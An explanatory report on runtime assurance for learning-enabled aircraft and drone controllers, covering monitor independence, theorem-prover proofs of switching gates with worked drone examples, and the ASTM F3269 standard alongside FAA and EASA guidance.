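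In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a NASA memorandum with recommendations for aviation regulators, Brat and Pai (2023) state that conditions that make the learned function fail must not disable the monitor or the fallback. The monitor should be as independent of the learned function as possible, and it must confirm that its inputs are valid. For a gated controller, this means looking for shared sensors, power supplies, processors, memory and communication lines. It also means looking for shared mistakes, such as using one wrong model both to train the network and to certify the fallback controller.

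Actuators are an exception because both controllers must use them. Separating the software cannot protect the fallback controller from a weak motor, so the designer has to detect the weakness or allow for it in the margin.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) described an early attempt by the aerospace company Collins at independent monitoring. A neural network used camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft was from the centreline. Three conventional monitors estimated the same distance from GPS, classical image processing and inertial sensors, and the system used the estimate with the highest confidence. It could let the aircraft continue, slow it down or stop it. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway.

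To produce realistic errors, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In these demonstrations, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

The three monitors used different algorithms, which protected against a mistake in any one of them, but they were not fully independent because they could share bad data. The image-processing monitor depended on a camera, as the network did, so glare could mislead both. That monitor's estimate also reset the GPS position, and the inertial monitor started from the better of the other two estimates, so a single error in the images could spread to all three.

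Cofer also asked whether the monitor and the backup can be simpler to verify than the learned component. They can be for a taxiing aircraft, which only needs to brake. An aircraft in flight or a balancing robot cannot simply stop, so its backup has to solve much of the original control problem.

### What a theorem prover can check

Written proofs can also contain mistakes, such as the Taylor test that checks only the end of a control period. A theorem prover is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from explicit logical rules. The NASA framework uses one called PVS, in which Slagel and colleagues have already proved the general rule for switching gates. To apply the rule, engineers prove the framework's three statements for their own machine, and PVS checks those proofs as well. Trying to prove the braking example revealed how often the gate has to check the state, a requirement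 that an informal argument can easily overlook.

Slagel, White and colleagues extended the framework with a rule for returning control and applied it to three drone problems in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*. The new rule adds a fourth statement to prove, that the condition for using the learned controller holds whenever the condition for staying in fallback mode no longer does.

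In one of their problems, a drone meets another head-on in a narrow street and must sidestep it by a distance D. With a sideways acceleration of A, this takes √(2D/A) seconds. If each drone flies at up to V_max and the gate samples every τ seconds, the fallback controller has to take over unless the gap exceeds

D + 2V_max(τ + √(2D/A)).

For D = 10 metres, A = 5 metres per second squared, V_max = 15 metres per second and τ = 0.5 seconds, the gap must be more than 85 metres. The proof also requires τ to be below √(2D/A), which is 2 seconds here.

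In another problem, a fixed-wing aircraft must stay inside a circular airspace. The learned controller flies the aircraft freely in an inner circle. In the surrounding ring, the fallback controller turns the aircraft until it points to the centre and then flies it straight there. The ring must be at least as wide as the distance flown between two samples plus twice the largest turning radius. The proof showed that the inner circle also needs a minimum size, because if it is too small, the aircraft can circle the centre without ever pointing at it.

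A machine-checked proof applies to the formula in the proof file, which may differ from the one in print. In the third problem, a drone follows another and must not come closer than D. Suppose both fly at 10 to 20 metres per second, the follower brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and the gate samples once per second. In the worst case, the follower gains 10 metres before the gate reacts and another 10 while it brakes, so the gate has to act at D + 20 metres. The published formula gives D + 7.5 metres. It also requires a smaller gap when the gate samples less often, although the gap should be larger. PVS should not accept such a condition for the dynamics described, so this is probably a misprint, but an engineer who copied the formula from the paper would build an unsafe gate.

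Even with the right formula, PVS checks only that the conclusion follows from the model. It does not establish that the drone brakes at the stated rate, that the other drone keeps within its speed limits, that the sensor readings are exact or that the sampling interval never exceeds τ. Most of the assumptions in the table above therefore still need physical evidence. The proof also does not show that the program on the aircraft implements the model correctly. Slagel and colleagues state that they do not address the difficulties of industrial deployment.

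These proofs also concern safety rather than stability. If the designer chooses a sublevel set of V as the safety property, the same rule proves that the plant stays in that set, and hence that its state is bounded. The extended framework's rule about regaining the normal operating condition shows only that some run does so. For a fixed fallback controller without disturbances, finding such a run can amount to choosing the right moment to stop. With disturbances, one favourable run would satisfy the rule even if others never recovered, whereas a stability proof has to cover every run.

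### What aviation guidance requires

The main published standard for such gates is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), which the international standards organisation ASTM issued in 2021. ASTM calls the learned controller a complex function and surrounds it with an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. It offers this arrangement as an alternative to proving the complex function itself during design. One stated aim is to let a manufacturer update the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval, and a proof that holds for every network would support that aim.

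In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain how the drafting group intended the standard to work. At every operating point of the complex function, a monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the designer has to add it or prohibit operation there. This is close to the requirement that the plant stay in the recoverable region. The protective components also need the same level of assurance as the function they guard, so if a failure of the learned controller could be catastrophic, the gate and the fallback controller have to meet the strictest development requirements.

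The standard requires stability only in connection with switching. Brat and Pai report a requirement that transitions between the two controllers adequately address "transients, timing, latency, and stability". According to Nagarajan and colleagues, designers must deal with chattering before they let the gate return control. An appendix to the standard gives an example of the timing requirement. These accounts don't mention any requirement for a Lyapunov function or a dwell time, or specify whether the state must converge or only stay bounded. The designer and the certification authority have to agree on these points.

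Brat and Pai go further in their own recommendations. They want the gate's responses to be stable, which they define as reaching and maintaining a desired steady state within a defined time. Read literally, this definition is stricter than asymptotic stability, which sets no deadline. The endless cycle in the running example would not meet it, although the state stays bounded. They also recommend that engineers verify the recovery function from any viable state in which the monitor may activate it, which amounts to certifying the recoverable region.

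The standard F3269-21 lets a gate replace conventional assurance of the learned function. Brat and Pai disagree and keep the usual obligations, because the learned component may interact with the rest of the aircraft in unexpected ways. They add that machine learning raises assurance problems that a gate does not solve, and cite *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023), which found that the aviation literature gives practitioners little guidance on how to design an architecture for safety. The mathematics supports the standard's position only if all the assumptions hold. If a sensor fault or a shared processor breaks one of them, a well-tested network still gives some protection.

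Brat and Pai wrote their memorandum to inform the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so it contains proposals rather than FAA rules. For the overall design, they point to a 1988 FAA circular on fail-safe systems. The FAA's own *Initial Investigations Into Alternate Certification Approaches Using Run-Time Assurance for Small Aircraft* (2019) looked into gates for autopilots. An FAA software specialist also contributed an example to the ASTM standard in which a gate guards an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, and the pilot serves as a second fallback who can disconnect the autopilot or take the controls.

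European regulators have concentrated on the learned component. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) lists evidence that authorities might ask for, including the system's intended function and limits, the quality of the training data, the model's robustness, the role of human operators and monitoring after deployment. The paper does not mention stability. A stability proof would naturally fit under its question about validation in normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, but an applicant could answer that question with tests alone.

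EASA's first detailed proposal, published in November 2025, also leaves out many learned controllers. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers systems that assist or work with humans and that use supervised or unsupervised learning. Reinforcement learning, which developers often use to train controllers, is to follow later. The first proposal could therefore cover a network trained to imitate a pilot but not one trained by trial and error to do the same job, even if both had the same gate and the same proof.
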